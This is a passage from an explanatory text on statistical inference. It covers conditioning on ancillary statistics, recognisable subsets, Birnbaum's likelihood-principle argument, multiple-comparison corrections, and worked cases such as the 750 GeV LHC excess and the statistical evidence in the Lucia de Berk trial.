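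The second method shortens the average interval by lowering the poor instrument's coverage from 95% to 90%, which shortens its interval by 64 units, and raising the good instrument's coverage to almost 100%, which lengthens its interval by only 6. Someone who cares only about overall coverage and average length should prefer this method. But a scientist using the poor instrument would get an interval labelled 95% from a method that covers the true value 90% of the time with that instrument. Fraser imagines a consultant who advertises unusually short intervals and achieves them by giving clients with good instruments longer intervals than they need and clients with poor instruments shorter intervals than they should have.

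Cox's own version tested whether the true value is zero or something larger. Suppose the coin toss selects the poor instrument and the reading is 150. That is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.067 and is not significant at the 5% level. The test that best detects real effects across both instruments uses a cutoff of 128 for the poor one and 5 for the good one, so it counts 150 as significant. Its false alarm rate is about 10% with the poor instrument and almost zero with the good one, which averages 5%.

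The reading has become significant only because the coin might have picked a different instrument. Cox thought this fact "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" known to come from the poor instrument. He granted that the second test was suitable for someone who wants a rule with certain long-run properties, although he doubted that those properties were sensible to want. He thought the test was "surely no good" for someone asking what can be learned from the data.

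### Ancillary statistics

Cox advised including only outcomes similar to the actual one in all respects that do not help to distinguish between possible values of the unknown quantity. Which instrument was used is one such respect, because the coin's probabilities are the same whatever the scientist is measuring. Fisher had called this kind of feature an ancillary statistic, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. An ancillary statistic often shows how precise the data are without indicating the quantity's value.

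The restriction matters because fixing an informative feature discards evidence. Once we fix the number of heads in Dr Bloggs's twelve tosses, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whether or not the coin is fair, so the tosses can no longer help us tell whether it is biased. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics does not include this restriction.

Researchers often condition on ancillary statistics without mentioning it. An agronomist who uses regression to study how rainfall affects a crop calculates the uncertainty for the rainfall that fell, even though next year's rainfall would be different. Cox gives regression as an example of such conditioning.

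Other cases are less clear-cut. Suppose two equally busy roads had 4 and 12 accidents last year, and we want to know whether one is more dangerous. The total of 16 depends on how common accidents are in general, so it is not strictly ancillary. Cox argued that it still gives no direct information about the ratio of the two risks, and recommended treating it as fixed. If the roads are equally dangerous, each of the 16 accidents was equally likely to happen on either, and the chance that the first road had 4 or fewer is 2,517/65,536, or about 0.038. Fisher's treatment of the total number of recoveries in a two-by-two table rests on similar reasoning.

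### Welch's opposite verdict

The British statistician B. L. Welch had considered a related example in 1939 and argued against conditioning. According to Fraser, the example involves two measurements, each equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the true value. The gap between the measurements is ancillary because it depends only on their errors, but it matters a great deal for precision. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) illustrates this with two samples. If the measurements are 0.99 and 1.01, the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.49, but if they are 0.51 and 1.49, it must lie between 0.99 and 1.01.

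Fraser gives formulas for three kinds of 75% interval. Applied to these samples, they produce the following ranges.

| | Measurements 0.99 and 1.01 | Measurements 0.51 and 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible true values | 0.51 to 1.49 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Interval with 75% coverage for every gap | 0.63 to 1.37 | 0.9925 to 1.0075 |
| Interval that is best at excluding wrong values | 0.84 to 1.16 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
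| Interval that is shortest on average | empty | 0.99 to 1.01 |

The shortest method gives an interval that contains every possible value when the gap is more than 0.134 and is empty when the gap is smaller, which happens 25% of the time. The interval contains the true value the other 75% of the time, so it meets the definition of a 75% interval. Its average length is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the method in the second row. The method in the third row also includes every possible value when the gap is large, which happens 42% of the time, but when the gap is as small as 0.02, its intervals contain the true value only about 32% of the time.

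Welch judged methods by their power, and by that standard the interval in the second row is worse. Fraser attributes the disagreement partly to Welch being concerned with making decisions and Cox with drawing inferences. A firm that processed thousands of pairs of measurements and paid for each unit of length could reasonably use the shortest method and accept that a quarter of the results would be useless. But nobody who has seen the gap can believe the 75%, because they then know whether the interval is right or wrong.

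### Recognisable subsets

Fisher tried to state in general terms when a probability applies to a particular case. Zabell (1992) explains in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* that by 1956 Fisher thought a probability statement involved a reference set, a claim that the case belongs to it, and a claim that it has no recognisable subset. A recognisable subset is a part of the reference set that we can identify from the data and where the probability is different. Welch's 75% fails this test because we can recognise the pairs with small gaps.

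Fisher used the idea to criticize another of Welch's methods, a test for comparing the averages of two groups whose spreads may differ. Casella describes the criticism in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*. When the two samples have the same spread, which anyone can check from the data, Welch's test rejects a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate allows.

The American statistician Robert Buehler turned the idea into a betting game in 1959. Cousins applies it to a problem from particle physics. Peter measures the mass of a particle, which cannot be negative, with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. He adds 1.64 to each measurement and announces with 95% confidence that the mass is no larger than the result. Since he is right 95% of the time, he should be willing to offer odds of 19 to 1 that he is right.

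Paula knows no more about the mass than Peter does, but she bets against him only when his measurement is negative. If the true mass is zero, half of all measurements are negative, and 5% of all measurements are below −1.64, which makes Peter's limit negative and therefore wrong. So Paula wins 10% of her bets. In 100 bets of £1 at 19 to 1, she wins £190 on ten and loses £90 on the other ninety, on average. If the mass is larger, she wins more often.

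Buehler called a subset relevant if, whatever the true value is, the method's success rate within it differs from the stated rate in the same direction and by at least some fixed amount. A subset is only semi-relevant if the direction is constant but the difference can shrink towards zero. Peter's negative measurements are a relevant subset. They are not defined by an ancillary statistic, because a particle with a large mass rarely gives a negative measurement. Recognisable subsets can therefore reveal that a probability is misleading even where Cox's advice does not apply.

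The stated 95% is too high for Peter's negative measurements, but he can't work out the right figure because it depends on the true mass, which he doesn't know. The success rate for these measurements is at most 90%, and it falls to zero as the true mass grows. Cousins prefers to replace the method with one that he and the physicist Gary Feldman developed, which never produces an impossible limit. In some cases it gives a range with a lower end above zero instead of only an upper limit.

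### A subset for Student's t

Fisher thought his requirement held for Student's t, the standard method for estimating an average when the amount of variation is unknown. With two observations, its 50% interval runs from one observation to the other. Each is equally likely to be above or below the true average, so they fall on opposite sides of it half the time. Fisher maintained that no one could recognise a group of samples for which the figure would differ from 50%. Zabell points out that Fisher asserted this without proof, and that Barnard had questioned it in letters.

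In 1963 Buehler and his colleague Feddersen found such a group. They looked at samples of two whose average is close to zero compared with the distance between the observations, and showed that the interval contains the true average more than 51.8% of the time in this group, whatever the true average and the amount of variation. Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, found a larger difference. He calculated the ratio

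|average of the two observations| / (half the distance between them)

and took the samples for which it is no more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In that group the interval contains the true average at least two-thirds of the time. The group consists of the pairs with opposite signs and the pairs in which one observation is at least 2.41 times as large as the other, so 3 and 10 belong to it, but 9 and 10 do not.

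If the true average is zero, the group contains three-quarters of all samples. The interval contains zero exactly when the two observations have opposite signs. Such pairs make up half of all samples, and all of them are in the group. The success rate within the group is therefore 1/2 divided by 3/4, or two-thirds. If the true average is far from zero, two observations close to it will usually be similar and fall outside the group. The pairs that do fall in the group tend to be unusually far apart, so their intervals are wide and more likely to contain the true average.

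Brown proved that a subset of this kind exists for every confidence level and every sample size of two or more. For the 95% interval with two observations, his formula gives a subset with a success rate of at least 97.4%.

This disproves Fisher's claim, but it does much less damage to the t interval than Paula does to Peter. The interval is right more often than it should be inside the group, so it must be right less often outside it. But when the true average is far from zero, nearly all samples are outside the group and the shortfall almost disappears. Robinson (1976) proved that the t interval has no subset in which its success rate is too low by a fixed amount for every true value. Casella reports that Robinson considered this the right standard, because ruling out every semi-relevant subset would rule out most ordinary methods. (The shortfall does matter to researchers who report an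 interval only after a significant test, since they are selecting samples from outside such a group.)

Brown doubted that his result would lead to a useful new procedure. One reason to agree is that the group depends on where zero is. A sample of two temperatures, 3°C and 10°C, belongs to it, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 37.4 and 50, do not. A statistician could choose any other number in advance and define a group of samples whose average is close to that number. The interval would succeed too often for samples inside each group and too seldom for samples outside it, and the same sample would be inside some groups and outside others. Cousins notes that Buehler had already seen that overlapping subsets can have opposite biases, so no one can correct the stated confidence for all of them at once.

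Casella distinguishes a recognisable set from a meaningful reference set. Poor performance on a set that nobody has reason to use for inference may not be a serious criticism of a method. Fisher was, in Casella's view, good at choosing meaningful sets, but he left no general procedure for doing so.

A Bayesian method is one way to avoid recognisable subsets. If the prior is a genuine probability distribution, the resulting intervals have no relevant or semi-relevant subsets under the probabilities the method itself assigns. However, Casella explains that such intervals cannot in general guarantee a stated success rate for every possible true value.

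### Where conditioning runs out

Many experiments have no ancillary statistic to condition on. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) gives an example with only two outcomes, one of which has a probability of 10% under one hypothesis and 20% under the other. The probability of any feature that distinguishes the outcomes depends on the hypothesis, so no smaller reference set is available.

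An experiment can also have several ancillary statistics that cannot all be used together. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota describe two coins that each land heads half the time under both of two hypotheses. The coins match 20% of the time under the first hypothesis and 60% under the second. Each coin alone is ancillary, but the pair contains all the evidence.

The choice between ancillaries can change the verdict. Suppose a census shows that half of a country's voters are women and a third live in the city, but not how sex and residence are related. A researcher samples 24 voters and finds 12 women and 8 city-dwellers, exactly as many as expected. Seven of the 8 city-dwellers are women, although 4 would be expected if sex and residence were unrelated. Neither the number of women in a sample nor the number of city-dwellers depends on how the two are related, so both are ancillary.

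| What the calculation keeps fixed | Chance of 7 or more city women if sex and residence are unrelated |
|---|---|
| Only the sample size | 0.091 |
| The sample size and the 12 women | 0.066 |
| The sample size and the 8 city-dwellers | 0.035 |
| All three | 0.014 |

At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the result is significant if the researcher conditions on residence but not if they condition on sex. Cox's advice gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It also doesn't justify conditioning on both, because the two totals together are not ancillary. If every city voter were a woman, for example, a sample could never contain more city voters than women, so the two totals together give some information about the relationship between sex and residence.

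Cox dealt with this by assuming that there is a single finest way to divide the outcomes. The statistician Debabrata Basu showed that this assumption can fail, and Casella quotes his complaint that in one example the argument leads to a "totally unacceptable" reference set. Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, wrote that he knew of no sound counterexample to conditioning. But he added a footnote about a counterexample by Philip Dawid, in which conditioning on the wrong kind of ancillary loses information. He limited his theory to ancillaries he called proper.

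Even when there is only one ancillary, conditioning on it can leave very few outcomes to compare. In another of Cox's examples, an observation x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and its probability density is 1 + 2θx, where θ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. If θ is zero, all values of x are equally likely, and if θ is positive, higher values are more likely. The distance of x from zero has the same distribution whatever θ is, so it is ancillary. Once we fix that distance, only the sign of x can vary. A test of whether θ is above zero then has only two possible p-values, 0.5 for a positive observation and 1 for a negative one.

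Cox admitted that this looks curious but thought it reasonable. An observation of 0.49, for example, is weak evidence against θ = 0, because no value of θ makes it even twice as probable as θ = 0 does. Its p-value over all possible values of x is 0.01, which makes the evidence look strong. The p-value of 0.5 comes closer to conveying how weak the evidence is, although no single observation could ever be significant on this basis.

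If we keep narrowing the set, we reach a class of one, the same problem that made Alfred's case so difficult. Conditioning on everything about the data leaves only the outcome that happened. A confidence interval calculated from those data either contains the true value or does not, so its success rate is 100% or 0%, and we don't know which. The rate can be 95% only if some features of the data can vary.

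### Birnbaum's theorem

Birnbaum's 1962 argument for the likelihood principle showed how much conditioning can commit a person to. It starts from two principles that many statisticians accept. The conditionality principle holds that if a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of two experiments to carry out, the evidence is the same as if they had carried out the chosen one without the toss. The sufficiency principle holds that results provide the same evidence about an unknown quantity if they differ only in ways unrelated to it. For example, the order of the heads and tails in twelve planned tosses makes no difference to the evidence about the coin's bias.

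The proof can use Dr Bloggs's experiments. Suppose he first flips a separate, fair coin to decide whether to toss twelve times or until the third tail. Under either design, he gets nine heads and three tails.

1. The likelihoods of this result under the two designs are proportional, so knowing which design the fair coin picked adds nothing about the bias. By the sufficiency principle, the two results of the combined experiment are equally strong evidence.
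2. By the conditionality principle, each result is exactly as strong as it would be if Dr Bloggs had used that design without flipping the extra coin.
3. Nine heads and three tails are therefore equally strong evidence under either design, as the likelihood principle requires.

P-values do not behave this way. If we ignore which design the fair coin picked, the p-value is 0.053, the average of the values for the two designs. If we condition on the design, it is 0.073 for twelve tosses and 0.033 for tossing until the third tail. Someone who uses p-values can follow one principle or the other in this experiment, but not both.

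Mayo thinks Birnbaum's argument contains an error and has criticised it in several papers. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota explain that she considers the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen an essential part of the evidence, so she sees no flaw in drawing different conclusions from results with proportional likelihoods. On this view, the experiment with the extra coin and the experiment without it have different sets of possible outcomes, and treating their evidence as equal assumes what people who use p-values dispute.

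In 2013 the statistician Michael Evans examined what the proof establishes. Conditioning directly links an experiment to a narrower version of itself, but it does not necessarily link two narrower versions to each other. With the two coins that tend to match, we can condition on the first coin or on the second, but we cannot get either of the resulting experiments by conditioning within the other. The proof joins direct links into chains and assumes that the strength of evidence stays the same along each chain. Evans questioned whether someone who accepts each link has a good reason to accept the chain.

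Lincovil Curivil and Patriota have settled the mathematics for experiments with finitely many outcomes and hypotheses. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They also checked counterparts of all ten of Evans's numbered results. Any two results with proportional likelihoods can be joined by a chain of four conditioning steps, so a method that gives the same answer across every such step must obey the likelihood principle. This holds even if we don't assume the sufficiency principle. The usual p-value based on a likelihood ratio satisfies the sufficiency principle but not the conditionality principle.

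Birnbaum's proof leaves open whether conditioning keeps the evidence the same. If it does, the chain cannot fail, because things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota mention statisticians who think instead that conditioning improves the analysis. That is a natural reading of Cox, who said that one of the two tests for the instruments was better than the other. Birnbaum's proof needs to move both ways between the experiment with the extra coin and the one Dr Bloggs carried out. On this reading we can move from the first to the second, but we have no reason to move from a real experiment to an imaginary one that includes a coin nobody flipped.

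In 1975 the statistician John Kalbfleisch made a related distinction between ancillaries that come from the experiment itself and those that exist only in the mathematics, and he proposed a narrower principle of conditioning. Someone who makes such a distinction can agree with Cox about the two instruments, because a coin toss actually decided which one was used, and still hold that Dr Bloggs's stopping rule matters.

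## How many comparisons are counted

A researcher who tests the data again after every new batch of patients has many chances of a false alarm, and so does one who tests many hypotheses once each. Suppose a company compares a useless drug with a placebo on 14 unrelated outcomes, such as headaches, sleep and blood pressure, and the best result has a p-value of 0.01. A single test would give a p-value that low only 1% of the time, but the smallest of 14 will be 0.01 or lower in about 13% of such trials.

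If m independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

because (1 − 0.05)^m is the chance that none of them gives one.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.7 | 0.0036 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 0.0005 |

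Statisticians call the tests in such a calculation a family of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, in the last column, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by that number. The drug company's 0.01 becomes 0.14. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But if the 14 outcomes were nearly the same measurement, the chance of a false alarm would be close to 5% without any correction, and Bonferroni would be needlessly strict.

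The Bonferroni correction is also very strict for large families. A biologist who tests 20,000 genes will find about 1,000 p-values below 0.05 even if no gene is affected, but the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0000025, which many real effects would not meet. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged results that are false alarms. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for planning laboratory research, describes this approach as usually less strict.

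The standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit, and flags it and all the smaller ones. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024 and 0.041, and four above 0.1. The first six limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so the method flags five results. Bonferroni would flag one, and a researcher who made no correction would flag six.

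### Rothman's case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected all such corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that they reduce false alarms only by missing more real effects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a particular effect in a single test has about a 46% chance with the Bonferroni cutoff for 14 tests, and about 25% with the cutoff for 100.

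Rothman also objected that corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis," which treats chance as the first explanation for everything. He argued that this hypothesis undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He added that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

His point about missed effects is correct, but how much it matters depends on how many of the tested effects are real. A strict cutoff does more harm to an epidemiologist who tests 14 plausible causes of a disease than to a biologist who tests 20,000 genes and expects nearly all of them to be irrelevant.

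The objection about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. Frane, a critic of Rothman, points out that the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false alarm even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. If four of the 14 outcomes really respond to the drug, the chance of at least one false alarm among the other ten is still 40% without the correction.

The researcher Thomas Perneger compared corrections to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests and learning only that some were abnormal. Frane also replies to this analogy, arguing that it describes a single test of all the hypotheses together, whereas the Bonferroni correction tests each hypothesis separately.

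*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) summarises Rothman's position as rejecting the assumptions that chance causes many unexpected findings and that no one would want to follow up a finding that chance could explain. A researcher can reject the second assumption and still correct for multiple comparisons. After a corrected p-value of 0.14, the researcher can still run another experiment, and whoever funds it can see how often chance alone would produce such a lead.

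### What belongs in the family

Anyone who corrects for multiple comparisons has to decide which tests to count. Suppose a researcher finds a p-value of 0.004. The numbers of tests below are invented.

| Family | Number of tests | P-value after the Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| This test alone | 1 | 0.004 |
| All tests in the paper | 10 | 0.04 |
| All tests on the dataset, across several papers | 50 | 0.20 |
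| All tests in the researcher's career | 2,000 | 1 |

If a correction for multiple comparisons counts every test in a scientist's career, an older scientist and a younger one could reach different conclusions from identical data. If it counts every test run on a dataset, a result could stop being significant years later because a stranger ran another test on the same public data. Counting only the tests in one paper avoids both problems but rewards researchers who split ten tests among ten papers.

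In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that the number of comparisons to count depends on the hypothesis. If a researcher will reject a joint hypothesis, such as "the drug has no effect at any dose", as soon as any one of three tests is significant, there are three chances to reject it wrongly, and a correction is necessary. If the researcher draws a separate conclusion about each dose from a single test, each conclusion has its own 5% error rate and needs no correction.

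Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, object that a company could exploit this rule. It could test three doses, find that only the third is significant, claim that it had tested three separate hypotheses, and market the third dose. If the drug does nothing and the tests are independent, the company has a 14% chance of getting a significant result for at least one dose.

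They propose that researchers should correct if, and only if, they emphasize some results more because of their small p-values. The family is then the set of tests from which the researchers picked those results. The three doses form a family, but a check that the patients in each group were of similar age does not belong to it, because the company would report that check whatever it showed. A company that reports all three p-values with equal emphasis doesn't have to correct, but it can't recommend the third dose either.

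This rule is better than counting by paper or career, because picking the best result makes a small p-value misleading. It is harder to apply when someone other than the researcher does the picking. If 20 laboratories each run one test and only the one with a significant result publishes, no laboratory has picked among its own tests, but readers see the best of 20 results.

### A bump at 750 GeV

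Particle physicists usually know which family they are searching. In December 2015, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and the Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV.) A new particle that decays into two photons would produce such an excess.

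Physicists report two figures for a bump, both in standard deviations, which the table converts into probabilities. The local significance describes how surprising the bump would be if they had looked only at that mass. The global significance describes how surprising it would be to find a bump that large anywhere in the range they searched. The ATLAS figures come from *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016). The CMS figures, which include data from 2012, come from a review, *Hadron Collider Searches for Diboson Resonances* (2018).

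| Experiment | Local significance | Chance at that place | Global significance | Chance anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1 | 1 in 56 |
| CMS | 3.4 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.6 | 1 in 18 |

The ATLAS team searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths from zero to 10% of the mass, where the width is how far the particle's mass spreads around its central value. The detector blurs neighbouring masses together, so the tests overlap and the team could not simply count them and use Bonferroni. Instead, it simulated many experiments with no new particle, searched the whole range in each, and recorded the smallest p-value. The global p-value is the share of simulated experiments whose smallest p-value was at least as low as the real one. The ratio between the two ATLAS probabilities suggests that the search was equivalent to about 370 independent tests.

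Searching more possibilities can raise both the local significance and the correction needed for the size of the search. The ATLAS excess had a local significance of 2.9 standard deviations for a narrow particle. The team also tried larger widths, and the local significance rose to 3.9 at the best-fit width of 45 GeV.

*First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) argued that the two experiments together justified more confidence. A bump in one determines where to look in the other, so the second result needs no correction for the range of masses searched. The paper put the total global significance above three standard deviations and called this strong evidence for new physics. The reasoning is sound in principle, since testing a mass fixed in advance involves only one comparison. But ATLAS and CMS were looking for many kinds of particles in many kinds of data,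 and a three-standard-deviation excess is not remarkable among hundreds of searches.

In 2016, ATLAS collected about four times as much data as in 2015 and did not confirm the excess. *Latest ATLAS results from Run 2* (2016) reports that the largest local significance between 700 and 800 GeV fell to 2.3, and the global significance to less than one. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports that a reanalysis had already reduced the local significance of the 2015 excess to 3.4. The CMS team's *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) found no excess near 750 GeV in the new data. When the team combined these with all its earlier data, the local significance there fell from 3.4 to 1.9. The largest bump in the 2016 CMS data was at about 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 and a global one below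 one. A search over a wide range tends to produce bumps like this by chance.

### Coincidences and double lottery winners

In everyday life, nobody states the range in advance. Statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller studied this problem in 1989. According to MathWorld's *Coincidence*, they defined a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that people see as meaningfully related despite having no apparent causal link. They also named the law of truly large numbers, which the statistics course CHANCE explains as the principle that almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. In *The odds of that*, Diaconis applies the law to a population of 280 million Americans. Something with a one-in-a-million chance per person per day happens about 280 times a day in a population that size.

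When someone wins a lottery twice, newspapers often report odds that Nautilus describes as technically correct but irrelevant to the question people should be asking. Suppose players pick six numbers out of 39 in one game and six out of 42 in another. Someone who buys one ticket for each has a 1 in 3,262,623 chance of winning the first and a 1 in 5,245,786 chance of winning the second, so the chance of winning both is about 1 in 17 trillion.

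That is the right figure for one named person with exactly two tickets. But nobody named the winner beforehand, and any double winner would have made the news. Suppose a country's lotteries produce 500 jackpot winners a year, and each winner then buys 500 tickets a year, each with a 1 in 5 million chance of winning. A past winner then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning again in any year. After six years, the past winners have played for a combined 9,000 years or so, and the chance that at least one has won again is about 59%. These figures are illustrative, but a double winner would be unsurprising under a wide range of similar ones.

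The same arithmetic applies to a lottery that draws the same six numbers twice. With six numbers out of 42, the chance that a given draw repeats the one before is 1 in 5.2 million. After 2,697 draws, or about 26 years at two a week, there is an even chance that at least two of them match, because those draws form more than 3.6 million pairs.

Deciding how many coincidences belong in the family is harder. A newspaper would also have reported two jackpots for a pair of brothers, or one for a woman on the anniversary of her father's win. Physicists can simulate a search because they have written down its range, but no one has a list of everything that would have seemed remarkable. Such estimates can show that a coincidence is not astonishing, but they can't give its exact probability.

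### The case of Lucia de Berk

Courts face the same issue when a nurse is present at an unusual number of deaths. Dutch police arrested Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, in December 2001. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts in 2004. At the first trial, an expert testified that the probability of so many incidents happening during her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million.

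The expert, H. Elffers, used the calculation that biologists use for lists of genes, with shifts in place of genes. This calculation assumes that every shift is equally likely to have an incident. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the data for the p-values below.

| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents during her shifts | P-value |
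|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the first p-value by 27, because 27 nurses worked on that ward and any of them might have had such a run. This Bonferroni correction raised it to about 1 in 335,000. He did not correct the other two, because de Berk was already the suspect when he examined them. He then multiplied the three p-values to get 1 in 342 million.

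Multiplying the three p-values was a mistake, because the product of several p-values is not a p-value. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get a product of about 1 in a million. As Gill and colleagues point out, this method makes nurses look more suspicious the more hospitals they have worked in. The usual formula for combining three independent p-values converts Elffers's product to about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill and colleagues pooled the three wards instead and got 1 in 3.8 million, without a correction for the number of nurses.

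Those figures are still tiny, but they depend on which events people counted as incidents. The hospitals had no formal definition of an incident. Investigators relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew that de Berk was the suspect, and they discarded incidents outside her shifts. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified certain incidents as suspicious because she was present. Gill and colleagues calculated how the result for the children's hospital changes if the investigators missed a few incidents on other nurses' shifts. The last column applies Elffers's correction for 27 nurses.

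| Missed incidents | Probability for de Berk | After correcting for 27 nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 335,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 42,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 70 |

Eight missed incidents would mean an error in fewer than 1% of the shifts. Counting 27 comparisons was also a choice, since a similar run on any ward in the country would have raised the same suspicion. If there were 1,000 such wards, even the figure in the first row would become about 1 in 335.

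The baseline for the ward was wrong too. Elffers assumed that the children's hospital had an unusually high number of incidents. The ward had had even more two years earlier, but the investigators did not know this because the director had since changed the ward's name.

Gill and colleagues then dropped the assumption that all nurses are equally likely to experience incidents. Nurses differ in how readily they call a doctor, for example, and that call is often what turns an event into an incident. Across the three wards, the average rate was 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, so an average nurse would experience 3.13 in de Berk's 201 shifts. Gill and colleagues let each nurse's own rate vary around the average according to an exponential distribution. The probability of k or more incidents is then

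(3.13 / 4.13)^k

Under this model, a nurse who worked 201 shifts would have about a 1 in 49 chance of 14 or more incidents. If 27 nurses each worked 201 shifts, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them had 14 or more.

Gill and colleagues describe this variation between nurses as modest, which is debatable, because under their model one of two randomly chosen nurses has at least ten times the rate of the other in 18% of cases. They had no data on how much nurses differ, so we can't assume that 1 in 49 is closer to the true probability. But it does show that the verdict on de Berk's shifts depended on an assumption that nobody had checked. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) concluded in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* that the question of how to use statistics in such a case has no well-defined answer.

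The appeal court said that it had not relied on the calculations. But Gill and colleagues argue that improbability was still essential, since the court needed convincing proof of only one or two murders and treated the others as proven because De Berk's presence was so unlikely. Better statistics contributed to her release, but *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* attributes it mainly to the collapse of the evidence that she had poisoned the patient whose death started the investigation. She was acquitted in 2010.

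### Comparing only with datasets that raise the same question

In the de Berk case, investigators used the same data to pick a suspect and to test her. A Bonferroni correction allows for this by counting the other people they might have picked. Another approach restricts the reference set to datasets that would have led to the same question. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews methods of this kind, which extend conditional inference to questions that come from the data.

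If a government tries ten teaching programmes and adopts the one with the best result, the winner was probably lucky as well as good, so its result will tend to overstate its effect. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this situation and checked how often an ordinary 90% confidence interval contained the winner's true effect. When all the candidates were equally good, the interval contained it less than 1% of the time. When one was clearly the best, the figure was 89%, because that candidate won in nearly every dataset and selection made little difference.

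A similar problem arose when an algorithm sorted cells into types by their gene activity and researchers then used the same data to estimate how much the types differed. When there were no real types, the 90% intervals contained the true value 37% of the time.

A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals and fixes the overall rate, but it works better in some cases than in others. In another simulation, one candidate had a true effect of 4 standard deviations and the others had none.

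| Datasets | 90% intervals with Bonferroni | 90% intervals without correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% correct | 85.2% correct |
| The truly best candidate won | 100% correct | 93.6% correct |
| Another candidate won | 81.1% correct | 0% correct |

The corrected intervals are correct more than 90% of the time when the government has chosen the right programme, but less than 90% of the time when it has chosen the wrong one. Neufeld and colleagues think an interval should be correct 90% of the time whichever programme wins, though they grant that others may reasonably settle for 90% overall.

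To meet the stricter standard, an analyst can calculate probabilities only over datasets in which the same programme won. The exact method also holds the runner-up's result fixed. If the winner scored x standard deviations above zero and the runner-up scored l, the p-value for the hypothesis that the winner has no effect is

P(Z > x) / P(Z > l)

where Z follows the standard normal curve. Here are two cases in which the winner of ten programmes scored 3.0.

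| Runner-up's score | P-value as a single test | With Bonferroni | Conditional on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 2.8 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.53 |

In the first case, any score above 1.0 would have won, so a score of 3.0 is rare among winners. In the second, a programme had to score above 2.8 to win, and about half of the useless programmes that won would reach 3.0.

The second result is hard to accept as a summary of the evidence. If all ten programmes were useless, two or more would score at least 2.8 only about 3 times in 10,000, so at least one of these two probably works. The conditional test ignores this evidence because it uses the runner-up's score only as the threshold the winner had to exceed. Unlike the coin toss in Cox's example, the winner's identity is not ancillary, since effective programmes win more often, so conditioning on it discards evidence.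 Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting intervals can be extremely wide when the top scores are close.

Splitting the data is simpler. The analyst uses one part to choose the question and the other to answer it, and ordinary methods are valid for the second part. Physicists tested the 750 GeV bump this way, with the 2016 data as the second part. The drawback is that the data used to choose the question can't also be used to answer it.

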